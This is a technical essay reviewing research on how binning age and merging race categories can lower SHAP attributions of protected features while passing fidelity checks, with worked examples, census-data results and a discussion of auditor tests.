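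Two guarantees hold when the contribution of age is a straight line and each bin representative is the mean of its bin. The variance of the contribution cannot rise, and neither can its average size. The variance result follows from a standard decomposition, which Owen and Prieur use for model outputs. Applied to age $A$ and bin $K$, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[A \mid K]) + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid K)]$$

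$\mathbb{E}[A \mid K]$ is the mean age in a person's bin, or the rounded age. The last term, the average variance within bins, cannot be negative, so the rounded ages cannot vary more than the exact ages. With the boundary at 50, the exact ages have a variance of 186.7 and the average variance within bins is 58.7, so the rounded ages have a variance of 128. Multiplying the variances of the exact and rounded ages by $0.01^2$ shows that the variance of age's contribution to the score falls from 0.0187 to 0.0128. In a linear model with independent features, Owen and Prieur's global measure of importance equals this variance, so it would fall by 31%.

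The average size can fall but cannot rise, because attributions of opposite sign cancel when averaged. The 54- and 62-year-olds had positive attributions of +0.12 and +0.20, so replacing each with +0.16 leaves their average size unchanged. The under-50 bin had three negative attributions and one positive one, and its average size fell from 0.10 to 0.08. A vendor who wants a lower average therefore needs bins that combine people whom age helps with people whom it hurts.

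Neither guarantee applies to medians or midpoints. For example, suppose six people are aged 20, 20, 45, 55, 80 and 80, and the bins are split at 50. The bin medians are 20 and 80, so binning changes the two middle ages, 45 and 55, to 20 and 80. This raises the average size of the attributions from about 0.22 to 0.30.

The guarantees can also fail when the contribution is not a straight line. Suppose the model does not use age except to give a bonus to people between 33 and 37. None of the original six people qualifies, so age has zero attribution for all of them. After binning, the model scores four of them as 34-year-olds, so all four get the bonus and age becomes important for everyone. Grouping therefore does not automatically suppress a feature, and a vendor has to try different bins and check the results.

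### Opposite effects cancel when categories merge

Merging categories works much the same way. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the score of White applicants, subtracts 0.10 for Black applicants and makes no adjustment for Asian applicants. The three groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the background, so the average adjustment is +0.04. For each applicant, the attribution of race is their adjustment minus this average. Assume for now that if an analyst merges two groups, everyone in the merged group gets that group's average adjustment.

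| Applicant | Adjustment | Attribution with three categories | White and Black merged | Black and Asian merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Black | −0.10 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Asian | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Average size | | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.072 |

When White and Black applicants share a category, the advantage of one group nearly cancels the disadvantage of the other. The average importance of race falls by more than three quarters. A Black applicant who lost 0.10 because of race is given an explanation in which race helped slightly. Merging Black and Asian applicants leaves the average importance unchanged, because both groups were already below the average.

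Hwang and colleagues found especially large effects when they merged White and Black people into one group. They suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own and that merging dilutes it. Because opposite effects cancel, merging hides race most effectively when it combines groups that the model treats in opposite ways. Merging two groups that both do worse than average may hide very little.

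The assumption about the average adjustment is reasonable for a new linear model trained on the merged categories, because it would learn roughly that average. The assumption is less natural for a frozen model with separate White and Black columns. The vendor could enter 0.75 and 0.25, the two groups' shares of the merged category, and a linear model would then produce the average adjustment. But a tree compares each entry with a threshold, so it would treat 0.75 in the White column as either a one or a zero. If the tree scored everyone in the merged group as White, the average size of the attributions would be 0.032, twice the size under the average adjustment but still less than half of the original 0.072.

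### Adding up one-hot columns

Hwang and colleagues measure the importance of race by adding up the attributions of its one-hot columns. This sum often differs from the Shapley value that race would get as a single feature.

Suppose a model subtracts 0.30 from the score of Black applicants with low incomes and makes no other adjustment. Race has only two categories, each with its own column, and the background is one White applicant whose income is not low. The score to be explained is that of a Black applicant with a low income. If race is treated as a single feature, neither race nor income changes the score on its own, but together they lower it by 0.30, so each is assigned half, −0.15.

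With two race columns, the answer depends on how the model's formula uses them. Here are three formulas for the same rule.

| The model subtracts 0.30 if income is low and | White column | Black column | Sum for race | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White is 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| White is 0 and Black is 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| White is 0 or Black is 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

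The three models give every real person the same score, because each person has a 1 in exactly one race column. The models differ only on impossible inputs that belong to both categories or neither. SHAP creates such inputs when it takes one race column from the applicant and the other from the background data. Race ties with income in the first row, ranks above it in the second and ranks below it in the third. An auditor who added up the importance of the race columns could therefore reach different conclusions about three models that make identical decisions.

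Summing the SHAP values of the two race columns gives the wrong importance for race here because SHAP can add income between them. Suppose it adds the columns in the order White, income, Black. In the model that requires both race entries, the score falls when Black is added, so SHAP attributes the change to race. In the model that requires only one of them, the same order attributes the change to income. The sum is correct when the model adds a contribution from race to contributions from the other features. It can be wrong when two or more columns of an encoded feature interact jointly with another feature.

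Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, therefore recommend treating all the columns of a categorical feature as a single coalition in the calculation. They prove that this gives the same value as the unencoded feature, and their analysis covers both marginal and conditional Shapley values. Filom and colleagues likewise call adding up the columns' Shapley values "a common misconception". They use the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that considers only orders in which columns of the same feature are next to each other. The columns' Owen values add up to the Shapley value of the whole feature.

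Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, show that the simple sum is correct for conditional Shapley values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of features, and the groups are statistically independent. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they note that real data rarely meet them. In their simulations with ten features, the simple sum diverged from the Shapley value computed for the whole group as the correlation between groups increased, even for a linear model without interactions. Race, education and occupation are correlated in most census data, so an auditor using conditional values could not assume that the sum is correct.

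The size of the error depends on the model. Amoukou and colleagues (2022) built an artificial model in which three numerical features had different effects in each of three categories. In the example they plotted, the sum for the categorical feature had a different sign when they left out one category's column than when they used one column per category. In a test on census data with four categorical features (marital status, type of employer, race and education), replacing the sum with the coalition value changed the ranking in 10% of 5,000 cases. In one of these cases, education was important according to the sum but not according to the coalition value.

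That 10% may not carry over to other SHAP software. Amoukou and colleagues, whose 2021 paper reports the same experiment, computed the values with the path-dependent TreeSHAP algorithm. Filom and colleagues show that this algorithm can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function, so some of its results depend partly on the tree's structure.

The problem makes the race results of Hwang and colleagues harder to interpret. Their baseline has four race columns, and most of their merged versions have two. Suppose an effect appears only when SHAP includes all the race columns and one other feature. Summing the columns' SHAP values then gives race four fifths of the effect with four columns and two thirds with two, whereas race as a single feature would get half. Some of the change in the importance of race could therefore come from the number of columns alone. Other kinds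 of interaction would change the sum in the opposite direction, so the sums don't show how much of the change comes from the number of columns. Computing the coalition value for each grouping would remove that part.

Age has only one column in the attack, so its attributions don't need adding up, but its rank can still depend on how the vendor encodes the other features. If occupation has a total attribution of −0.18 and age has −0.12, occupation ranks higher. If the vendor splits occupation into three columns with −0.06 each, age ranks first. Hwang and colleagues report that age moved by as much as 20 places in a dataset with eight features, which is possible only if the ranking counts encoded columns separately. Patel avoided both problems by giving the explainers one column for each categorical feature and doing the one-hot encoding inside the model.

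### Binning to make explanations more stable

Researchers also bin features to estimate Shapley values accurately. To estimate a conditional Shapley value, Amoukou and colleagues need the model's average output among people who share the applicant's known features. But a dataset may contain nobody else with exactly the same age, income and working hours. They therefore divide each numerical feature into ten bins with about equal numbers of people, which gives them more matching cases and steadier estimates. They treat each feature's ten bin columns as a coalition, which they recommend for any categorical feature.

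They say the loss of information often has a negligible effect on the performance of tree-based models, and they cite results for random forests on 11 datasets. The error was one minus the AUC, where the AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a dataset of spam emails, the error was 0.01 for an ordinary forest, 0.02 for a forest that could split only at the boundaries of ten bins, and 0.14 with two bins. Ten bins did little harm on most datasets, but two bins were much worse on several.

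When Amoukou and colleagues tested their estimator for binned features, they also trained the model on binned data. The explanation and the model therefore used the same values, as they would for a lender that really makes its decisions with age bands. A vendor whose model uses exact age could cite this work to argue that binning makes explanations more reliable, but the test doesn't cover that case. Their result that encoding leaves Shapley values unchanged doesn't support the argument either, because it requires the new columns to determine the original value. Ten columns can do that for a feature with ten categories, but ten columns for age bands can't determine exact age.

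## How much did the importance of age and race fall in the experiments?

In the examples with made-up numbers, grouping made a protected feature less important for some people and more important for others. The data and the model determine which is more common in practice and how large the changes are. Hwang and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on US census data. In the sensitivity experiments, they trained a new model for each way of grouping age or race. In the attack experiments, they kept the model fixed and regrouped only the explainer's inputs. Their most striking result, a 20-place change in age's rank, comes from the sensitivity experiments, so it doesn't show what a vendor could achieve without retraining the model.

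### Two census tasks

Both tasks use 2018 data for Virginia from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The first dataset, ACS Income, describes 46,144 people by eight features, five of them categorical, and the model predicts whether each person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. According to Fairlearn, an open-source project on fairness in machine learning, ACS Income covers people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income of at least 100 dollars. The second dataset, ACS Public Coverage, describes 25,524 people by 16 features, 13 of them categorical, and the model predicts whether each person has public health insurance. Although neither task involves a loan, Hwang and colleagues treat the unfavourable prediction as a refused loan when they discuss an individual record from ACS Income.

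The researchers used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. They tuned it for accuracy and one-hot encoded all the categorical features. Their baseline uses exact ages and four race categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. Since the survey has eight race categories, even the baseline merges some of them.

They measured a feature's importance by its average SHAP value and by its average rank. The SHAP average presumably ignores signs, since positive and negative values would otherwise largely cancel. They plot both averages without stating the numbers, so their text gives the direction of most changes but few exact sizes.

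### Age in the retrained models

On ACS Income, age became more important as the number of bins grew. Its average SHAP value rose, its average rank moved towards first place, and it ranked first for a much larger share of people. Hwang and colleagues explain that finer bins obscure age less, so age affects the model's predictions more. If so, the SHAP values correctly reflected a change in the model. They do not report how accurate the retrained models were, so it is unclear how much accuracy a vendor would lose by using coarse bins.

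One part of this result seems contradictory. They write that importance grew with the number of bins among people for whom age ranked first, but also that the average SHAP value in this group stayed about the same. Both statements could be true if they refer to different groups. The people for whom exact age ranked first are the same however many bins there are, and age can lose importance for them. The people for whom age ranks first after binning change with the number of bins, and all of them are likely to have a large attribution for age. An auditor who examined only the cases where age ranked first might therefore find attributions as large as before and not notice that there were far fewer such cases.

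They also compared age's importance rank for each person before and after binning, using five or ten bins. Age rose in rank for some people and fell for others, by as much as 20 places. Where it had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places, though they do not say how often. They plotted the number of people with each change in rank on a logarithmic scale for readability, which suggests that some sizes of change were far more common than others.

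The fall of three to five places is partly a result of which people they selected. A feature in first place cannot rise, so any change to the ranking either leaves it there or lowers it. Even retraining on exact ages with a different random seed might lower some of these ranks, but they report no such comparison. The change in the share of people with age in first place is better evidence, because it counts people who join this group as well as those who leave.

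The 20-place change has a different problem, because the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately, and many of these columns probably have tiny attributions for any one person. Suppose age has an attribution of 0.03 and 20 columns have attributions between 0.01 and 0.03. Lowering age's attribution to just under 0.01 would move it down 20 places, although age hardly mattered before or after. Near the top of the list, a fall of a few places probably reflects a larger change in attribution. But age could lose two of those places to a single feature, such as marital status, if the columns for "married" and "never married" both moved above it.

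### Age bands and wrong predictions

Changes in age's rank were uneven across age bands. Hwang and colleagues counted the people in each equal-width band for whom age rose, fell or kept its rank. In the two graphs they single out, the third band had the most changes, although age had ranked first for only a few people in it. They conclude that binning can affect some demographic groups more than others. The straight-line example with six ages suggests one reason: people near the middle of the range start with small attributions, which a change in recorded age can easily outweigh. But the graphs show numbers of people, not percentages, and equal-width bands can hold very different numbers of people. A crowded band might therefore have the most changes simply because of its size.

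The changes also depended on whether the model's prediction was right. For people whose most important feature had been age, the researchers looked separately at correct and wrong predictions of each outcome. Ann is a false negative, someone the model wrongly gave the unfavourable prediction. Among false negatives on ACS Income, using four or seven bins moved age from first place to fifth or lower for a large share of people. The researchers suggest that a vendor who wanted age to look unimportant in these cases could choose either number.

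A vendor might plausibly want this, since people whom a model wrongly turns down have good reason to complain. In this experiment, though, the vendor would be choosing between newly trained models. The choice of four or seven bins also suggests that fewer bins do not always hide age better, and that where the boundaries fall matters too.

### Race in the retrained models

Hwang and colleagues report results for four one-versus-rest groupings of race, which keep one category separate and combine the others. The average SHAP value of race was lower than the baseline in all four. When only White people had a separate category, the average fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race ranked first fell drastically. When only Asian people had one, both measures fell considerably.

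In the Asian-versus-rest model, however, race had a higher average SHAP value than in the baseline among the few people for whom it still ranked first. They infer that these people are more likely to face discrimination based on race. That is possible, but a small category could produce the same pattern without any change in how the model treats its members. Suppose the model adds $c$ to the score of everyone in the separate category, whose members make up a share $p$ of the background data. The average adjustment is $pc$. Race then has an attribution of $(1-p)c$ for members of the category and $-pc$ for everyone else, and the average size is

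$$p\,(1-p)|c| + (1-p)\,p\,|c| = 2p(1-p)|c|$$

| Share in the category | Attribution for members | Attribution for everyone else | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95$c$ | −0.05$c$ | 0.095$\lvert c\rvert$ |
| 50% | 0.50$c$ | −0.50$c$ | 0.50$\lvert c\rvert$ |
| 90% | 0.10$c$ | −0.90$c$ | 0.18$\lvert c\rvert$ |

If a racial category contained 5% of people, race would have almost no importance for the other 95%, so its overall average importance would be low. Members of the category would make up most of the people for whom race ranked first, and their attributions would be nearly as large as the full adjustment. You also can't tell from the size of an attribution whether race helped or hurt the person.

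In their introduction, they say the sensitivity experiments found that merging White people with either Asian or Black people can reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. But the detailed results of those experiments cover only the one-versus-rest groupings. They report the near-zero result for White and Black people among the attack results, and they describe no such result for White and Asian people.

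### Two individual records

On the ACS Income record where age fell from first to fifth place, binning reduced the attribution of age from 0.99 to 0.37 while the model stayed frozen. Both explanations were consistent with the unfavourable prediction. The attributions are probably in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a favourable outcome, because SHAP usually explains XGBoost on that scale and one feature would rarely move a probability by 0.99. If so, the original attribution changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and the new one by a factor of about 1.4.

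Hwang and colleagues give inconsistent values for the importance of age before binning. They give 0.99 in the figure's caption, but elsewhere in the text they give the weight of age in the same figure as −0.59. The caption might omit the minus sign because it describes importance, but that would not explain the difference in size. Binning reduced the importance of age by 63% if the true value is 0.99, or by 37% if it is 0.59. Hwang and colleagues also describe the move from first to fifth as a decrease of five positions, although it is four. These look like editing errors, and age still lost first place, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

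They give a second example from ACS Public Coverage, a 22-year-old for whom the attribution of age became negligible after binning. They picked both records as illustrations, so the examples show that large falls are possible but not how common such falls are.

### Searching for better age bins

Hwang and colleagues ran the attack experiments on both datasets using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They then averaged the results.

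An automated search chose the age boundaries to make age look unimportant while keeping fidelity at least as high as equal-width bins achieved.

With the bin boundaries the search found, age ranked on average about as important as it did with exact ages, or less important, for every number of bins tested. The search also did better than equal-width bins in most cases. The paper reports very similar results against bins holding equal numbers of people but doesn't show them. It calls the attack significantly better than using exact ages but reports no statistical test for the ranks. At least 88% of the explanations still agreed with the original decisions.

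The advantage over exact ages shrank as the number of bins grew. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of optimizing many boundaries at once, which is plausible. A vendor with seven bins could closely approximate any two-bin grouping by making five of the bins so narrow that they contained almost nobody. The best seven-bin grouping should therefore hide age about as well as the best two-bin grouping. The requirement to agree with the original decisions may also have contributed. Finer equal-width bins stay closer to the exact ages, so they probably set a stricter standard.

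A better search could probably find more effective boundaries. The search can choose equal-width bins, which meet the consistency requirement by definition, so a perfect search would never do worse than equal-width bins. It is unclear whether the search used the same people whose average ranks appear in the results. Using the same people would be a serious flaw in an ordinary test of a model's accuracy, but it would matter less here because a vendor could tune the boundaries on the same file it was about to give the auditor.

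Average rank is also an imperfect measure of the attack's success. If the ranking counts one-hot columns separately, one person for whom age drops 20 places among columns with tiny attributions changes the average as much as five people for whom age drops from first to fifth. The search could therefore have succeeded partly by lowering age's rank where age hardly mattered to the prediction. The auditor in this scenario wants to know how often the model appears to use age, and average rank does not show this. A better measure would be the change in the share of people for whom age ranks among the top few features, ideally with each categorical feature counted once.

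A vendor facing a complaint from one applicant would have an easier task than finding boundaries that work on average across 46,144 people. It could search for a grouping that made age look unimportant for that applicant and kept her explanation consistent with the refusal. The experiments do not measure how often such a search would succeed.

### Merging race categories

The automated search works on numerical boundaries, so Hwang and colleagues chose the race groupings by hand. The grouping they highlight puts White and Black people in one category and Asian and Other people in another. On both datasets, race ranked far lower in importance with this grouping than with four separate categories. On ACS Public Coverage, merging White and Black people brought the importance of race close to zero. For the race groupings, at least 98% of the explanations agreed with the original decisions.

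Besides diluting the signal from being White, the merger may lower the measured importance of race by giving most people the same recorded race, since White and Black people make up the large majority of Virginia's population. In the straight-line example, race has an average importance of only 0.18$|c|$ when one category contains 90% of people, compared with 0.50$|c|$ for two equal groups. Race would still be important for the remaining 10%, but averaging over everyone would largely conceal this.

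A larger uncertainty about this result is how the researchers gave the merged category to the frozen model, which they do not explain. They might have trained a new model on the merged categories, in which case a low importance for race could accurately describe that model. The result therefore cannot establish that a vendor could hide a model's reliance on race without retraining it. Their published code may settle the question.

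The ranking method may also have exaggerated the fall. They add up the attributions of the race columns, but the 20-place changes for age suggest that they did not do the same for other features. The total for race would then be ranked against individual columns for features such as type of employer. Race might therefore start closer to the top of the baseline ranking than it would if every feature had a single total, and so have further to fall.

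### From Virginia to a lender's applicants

Both datasets come from a single state and year, and all the models belong to one family. An XGBoost model's score changes in steps with age, so moving someone across a threshold can change it abruptly, while a logistic regression's score would change smoothly. A lender's data from another state would also have a different mix of ages and races, which would change both the background data and the effect of any given grouping.

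The difference between predicting income and predicting repayment may matter more. Earnings usually rise with age early in a career, so age is useful for predicting income, and binning can remove a lot of its importance. A credit model with detailed repayment records might rely less on age. A vendor would then have less reliance on age to hide, but binning might also have a smaller effect, and the census results do not show how large it would be.

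Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied age and race separately, although protected features often interact. Their experiments therefore don't show whether hiding the importance of one would expose the other. In the calculation for Ann, making age look less important raised the attribution of education. If the attribution of race rose in the same way, a vendor could avoid suspicion of age discrimination but face questions about race. The vendor would then have to look for groupings of age and race that together made both look less important.

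They name the limited set of race groupings as another weakness and say that trying every grouping is computationally infeasible. That is true of features with many categories, since 15 categories can be grouped in about 1.4 billion ways. But their four race categories can be grouped in only 15 ways, and the survey's original eight in only 4,140. A vendor with a frozen model would not have to retrain it for each grouping, so the vendor could probably test them all. For race, then, the hand-picked groupings may understate what a vendor could achieve, provided there is a sensible way to feed merged categories to the model.

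Patel points out that Hwang and colleagues also did not compare the changes with the explainer's sampling noise. How much this matters depends on which SHAP algorithm they used, which they do not say. According to SHAP's *Census income classification with XGBoost*, TreeSHAP computes exact values for their type of model without sampling, so repeating an explanation would give the same result. KernelSHAP does sample, so if they used it, some of the small changes in rank could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.99 to 0.37. When Patel later binned age for a different frozen model, with each categorical feature in a single column, the overall rankings barely changed.

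## Why does the altered explanation still pass the fidelity check?

The altered explanation still passes because the fidelity measure depends only on the total of an explanation's numbers, and the manipulation mainly changes how much of that total is attributed to age. In Hwang and colleagues' attack on age, at least 88% of the altered explanations agreed with the original decisions, but this agreement doesn't guarantee that the explanations were still mostly right.

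### What the measure compares

An explanation counts as faithful if its attributions add up to the model's original decision. As before, $f$ is the frozen model and $q(x)$ is the applicant's row with the age rounded. Let $t$ be the approval threshold. Local accuracy, the property named by Lundberg and Lee, applies to the row that the explainer receives, so

$$\phi_0' + \sum_i \phi_i' = f(q(x))$$

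where the primes mark the numbers in the altered explanation. The explanation therefore implies approval if $f(q(x))$ is above $t$, whereas the model originally approved the applicant if $f(x)$ was above $t$. Write $D$ for the decision that the model makes on a row. The fidelity over $n$ people is then

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[D(q(x_j)) = D(x_j)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they don't. The attributions have dropped out. Fidelity is simply the share of people for whom the model makes the same decision on the altered and the original data, and an analyst could compute it without running SHAP at all.

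Two explanations can have the same total but give age completely different attributions. Hwang and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that the constraint, by keeping the regrouped feature faithful to the original model, also keeps it faithful to the original explainer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that methods whose attributions always add up to the output "pass trivially" if evaluators use the sum as a test of faithfulness.

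The formula doesn't depend on the background data either, so the misleading explanations Laberge and colleagues produced with a biased background sample would have a fidelity of 100%.

### Does the sum include the base value?

The derivation assumes that it does, but Hwang and colleagues describe the sum in two ways. In their introduction, they add up the feature weights and predict the favourable outcome if the sum is positive, without mentioning a base value. Later they correctly say that the attributions recover the model's output "minus a baseline".

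SHAP's documentation says that log-odds are the default scale for an XGBoost classifier. Zero log-odds means a probability of 0.5, so "approve if the total is positive" is a sensible rule if the total includes the base value. Without the base value, the rule only tests whether a person scored above the average. Suppose the average score is 0.60, the threshold is 0.50 and an applicant scores 0.55. The lender approves the applicant, but the attributions add up to −0.05, so even an unaltered explanation would count as unfaithful.

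The published figures suggest that the calculation included the base value. If it hadn't, nearly everyone whose score lay between the average and the threshold would have counted as a failure. But for one way of grouping race, fidelity was above 99.6% on both datasets, so fewer than 0.4% of people counted as failures. That could also have happened without the base value if the average lay almost exactly at the threshold in both datasets, but this seems unlikely. The fidelity of the explanations based on exact ages would help confirm this, because it should be 100% if the base value is in the sum, but the paper doesn't report it.

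### A faithful explanation of the wrong score

In the straight-line example with six ages, rounding the 22-year-old applicant's age to 34 changed the attribution of age from −0.20 to −0.08 and the total from 0.25 to 0.37. Both totals are below the threshold of 0.50, so the altered explanation counts as faithful, although the live model never gave this applicant a score of 0.37.

The vendor could go further, with the mean age in the background still at 42. If it recorded the applicant's age as 42, age would have an attribution of zero and the total would be 0.45, which is the base value of 0.60 minus 0.15 for credit history. If it recorded 46, age would have an attribution of +0.04, as if it had helped the applicant, and the total would be 0.49. Both explanations would be faithful, because only a recorded age above 47 would push the total over the threshold and contradict the refusal.

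A much smaller alteration can fail the check. A 38-year-old whose other features contribute −0.05 scores 0.51 with the exact age, and the lender approves. Rounding the age to 34 lowers the score to 0.47, which implies a refusal. The attribution of age changes by 0.04, a third as much as the 22-year-old's, but this explanation is unfaithful because the original score was close to the threshold.

### The reported figures

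Hwang and colleagues report the following fidelity percentages for their attack on age. The "Contradictions" columns convert each percentage into the approximate number of people per 1,000 whose explanation implies the opposite of the original decision.

| Age bins | Income: fidelity | Income: contradictions | Public Coverage: fidelity | Public Coverage: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.60% | 114 | 94.38% | 56 |
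| 3 | 91.37% | 86 | 95.99% | 40 |
| 4 | 92.39% | 76 | 96.95% | 31 |
| 5 | 93.15% | 69 | 96.85% | 32 |
| 6 | 94.67% | 53 | 97.25% | 28 |
| 7 | 94.59% | 54 | 97.43% | 26 |

With two bins, the contradictions on ACS Income involve about 5,260 of the 46,144 people. If the model was frozen, each of these people is evidence against the vendor, because the altered and original rows differ only in age. The model would therefore have given the same person the opposite decision at a different age.

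The paper is inconsistent about how the search affected fidelity. It says the search lowered fidelity more than equal-width bins did, but also that the search had to keep fidelity at least as high as equal-width bins did. Both could be true if the search met the requirement on one part of the data and the researchers measured the results on another. They give no figures for equal-width bins, so a reader can't check.

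Fidelity was higher for race:

| Race categories given to the explainer | Income | Public Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| White; everyone else | 98.56% | 99.57% |
| White and Black; Asian and Other | 98.10% | 98.00% |
| White and Asian; Black and Other | 99.16% | 99.65% |
| White; Black; Asian and Other | 99.72% | 99.67% |
| White; Asian; Black and Other | 99.65% | 99.74% |

The fidelity figures for race are probably high because race seldom decided the outcome by itself in these models, so changing it seldom reversed a decision. A feature can shift thousands of scores by a moderate amount without moving many of them across the threshold. The high figures therefore don't show that the altered explanations were more accurate about race than about age. On Public Coverage, merging White and Black people brought the importance of race close to zero, yet 98% of those explanations still counted as faithful.

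### Would the contradictions alert an auditor?

The auditor in this scenario has no record of the original decisions. SHAP's built-in check compares the attributions with the model's output for the rows that the user supplied, so it would pass for all 1,000 people. For the 22-year-old's supplied row, for example, the model's score and the explanation's total are both 0.37.

An auditor who did have the original decisions should be suspicious of even one contradiction, because SHAP's totals are exact apart from rounding error. Patel confirmed this for every KernelSHAP explanation in a later experiment. Fidelity would therefore be 100% if the explainer had received the same rows as the live model. With 114 contradictions per 1,000 people, a random sample of 25 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one. At the lowest fidelity for race, where there are 20 contradictions per 1,000,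 the same chance requires about 150 decisions.

But the auditor might not recognise 88.60% as a bad result, because lower figures are normal for another kind of explanation, the surrogate. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, trained to imitate a complicated one. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) defines a surrogate's fidelity as the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the original model. Analysts don't expect a short list of rules to copy every decision, so some disagreement doesn't worry them.

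Aïvodji and colleagues showed that high fidelity is weak protection even for surrogates. They trained surrogates to imitate unfair models while looking fairer than those models, a practice called fairwashing. Their logistic-regression surrogates showed less than half of the original model's unfairness, with fidelity above 92% on a census income dataset and above 81% on a dataset of criminal offenders. Honest surrogates had only slightly higher fidelity. The researchers concluded that detecting manipulated explanations from changes in fidelity alone is not viable, or at least very difficult.

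A vendor could use this background to dismiss the contradictions as approximation error. That excuse is wrong for SHAP, but others might be true. The vendor may have updated the model since making the decisions, or its staff may have overruled the model in some cases. The auditor can tell from a contradiction that the audit doesn't match the live system, but not why.

### Would a stricter check register the change?

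An auditor could require an explanation to do more than match the model's decisions. The table shows three checks of the altered explanation for the 22-year-old, first using the row the vendor supplied and then using the original record.

| Check | Supplied row, age 34 | Original record, age 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The total implies the same decision | Pass | Pass |
| The total equals the score | Pass: 0.37 and 0.37 | Fail: 0.37 and 0.25 |
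| Replacing age with the background ages moves the average score by the size of age's attribution | Pass: 0.08 and 0.08 | Fail: 0.08 and 0.20 |

The explanation passes every check on the supplied row because it is correct for a 34-year-old. The stricter checks help only an auditor who has the original record, or at least the original score.

An auditor who compared scores and allowed almost no difference would detect any rounding that changed the applicant's score. Patel measured how much scores change, though not to test detection. In an experiment on 120 people with another frozen model, binning age changed the median person's predicted probability by between 0.0004 and 0.0052, depending on the bins. An auditor who ignored differences below 0.01 would therefore have passed at least half of the explanations, whichever bins were used. With three equal-width bins, the change in age's attribution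 exceeded nearly all of SHAP's random variation for all 120 people, but only seven decisions changed, so fidelity would have been 94%. Even exact agreement between scores wouldn't expose a biased background sample, because the total would still equal the genuine score.

Computing fidelity only for people whose scores are near the decision threshold should produce more contradictions, because a small change is enough to reverse their decisions, though this is inferred from the definition of fidelity and hasn't been tested. The check would catch the 38-year-old with a score of 0.51 but miss the 22-year-old with 0.25. It would also miss borderline cases that rounding pushes away from the threshold. An auditor would need the original scores to know who is borderline, and could then compare the scores directly.

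An overall fidelity figure can hide large differences between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on two kinds of model in *The Road to Explainability* and found that fidelity differed significantly between subgroups. In the straight-line example, binning raises the total for a 22-year-old by 0.12 and lowers it for a 46-year-old by the same amount. The explanations would therefore wrongly imply approval for some people in their twenties and refusal for some in their forties. Hwang and colleagues don't report fidelity by age, so we can't tell whether this happened in their data.

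In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues test a check of this kind on surrogates. They calculate how often a surrogate agrees with the original model's approvals and refusals in each of two protected groups, then measure how far the two rates diverge. In one test, halving the surrogate's difference in approval rates between the groups quadrupled this divergence. A strict limit on the divergence also restricted a manipulator who knew about the check. For a model whose approval rates differed by 0.214 between the groups, a limit of 0.2 still allowed a surrogate with no difference, but with a limit of 0.1 the fairest surrogate had a difference of 0.107.

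Shamsabadi and colleagues didn't apply their method to SHAP or binned data. The method might detect the binning attack if the auditor grouped people by exact age. Grouping them by the vendor's bands would put the 22-year-old and the 46-year-old together, and comparing approval rates between bands could miss errors in opposite directions within the same band.

Changing a feature and observing the model comes closest to testing the attribution itself. For the 22-year-old's original record, replacing age with the background ages raises the average score by 0.20, while replacing credit history with its average value raises it by 0.15. The altered explanation ranks credit history above age, so the test would contradict it. A small change in age would be less useful because one extra year adds 0.01 to this model's score in both rows, whether the applicant is 22 or 34.

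Tests of this kind have a mixed record against other manipulations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) used the attack by Slack and colleagues, which makes a biased model behave differently on the artificial rows that explainers create, and checked whether a correct explanation scored better than a misleading one on each test. A test that altered the features ranked most important in an explanation failed in three of ten cases, and one that altered the least important features failed in seven.

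Those failures may not carry over to binning, which does not change the model's behaviour on artificial rows. But the choice of test can still matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness measures that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a vendor allowed to choose the measure might find one that favours its own explanation.

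Rawal and colleagues also tested their own method, AXE, which uses no artificial rows. It finds the real people who most resemble the applicant on the features an explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about the applicant. AXE rated the correct explanation higher in all ten cases. They didn't test it on binned data, where the vendor's alteration would probably affect it too. With only two age bands, a 22-year-old and a 46-year-old count as the same age, so age would appear to predict the model's decisions less well than it does.

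## Does the effect survive a second experiment and a different explainer?

Hwang and colleagues used only SHAP and did not measure how much its output varies by chance. Patel added that measurement and ran LIME on the same people. Binning age changed SHAP's attribution to age by more than its random variation, but hardly changed the order of the features. Binning usually changed LIME's attributions less than rerunning LIME did.

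### The same 120 people, explained repeatedly

Patel used UCI Adult, a standard test dataset extracted from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The model was a random forest, which averaged the outputs of 200 decision trees. Patel trained the model on 32,561 people, and it ranked high earners above low earners with an AUC of 0.9138 on 16,281 others.

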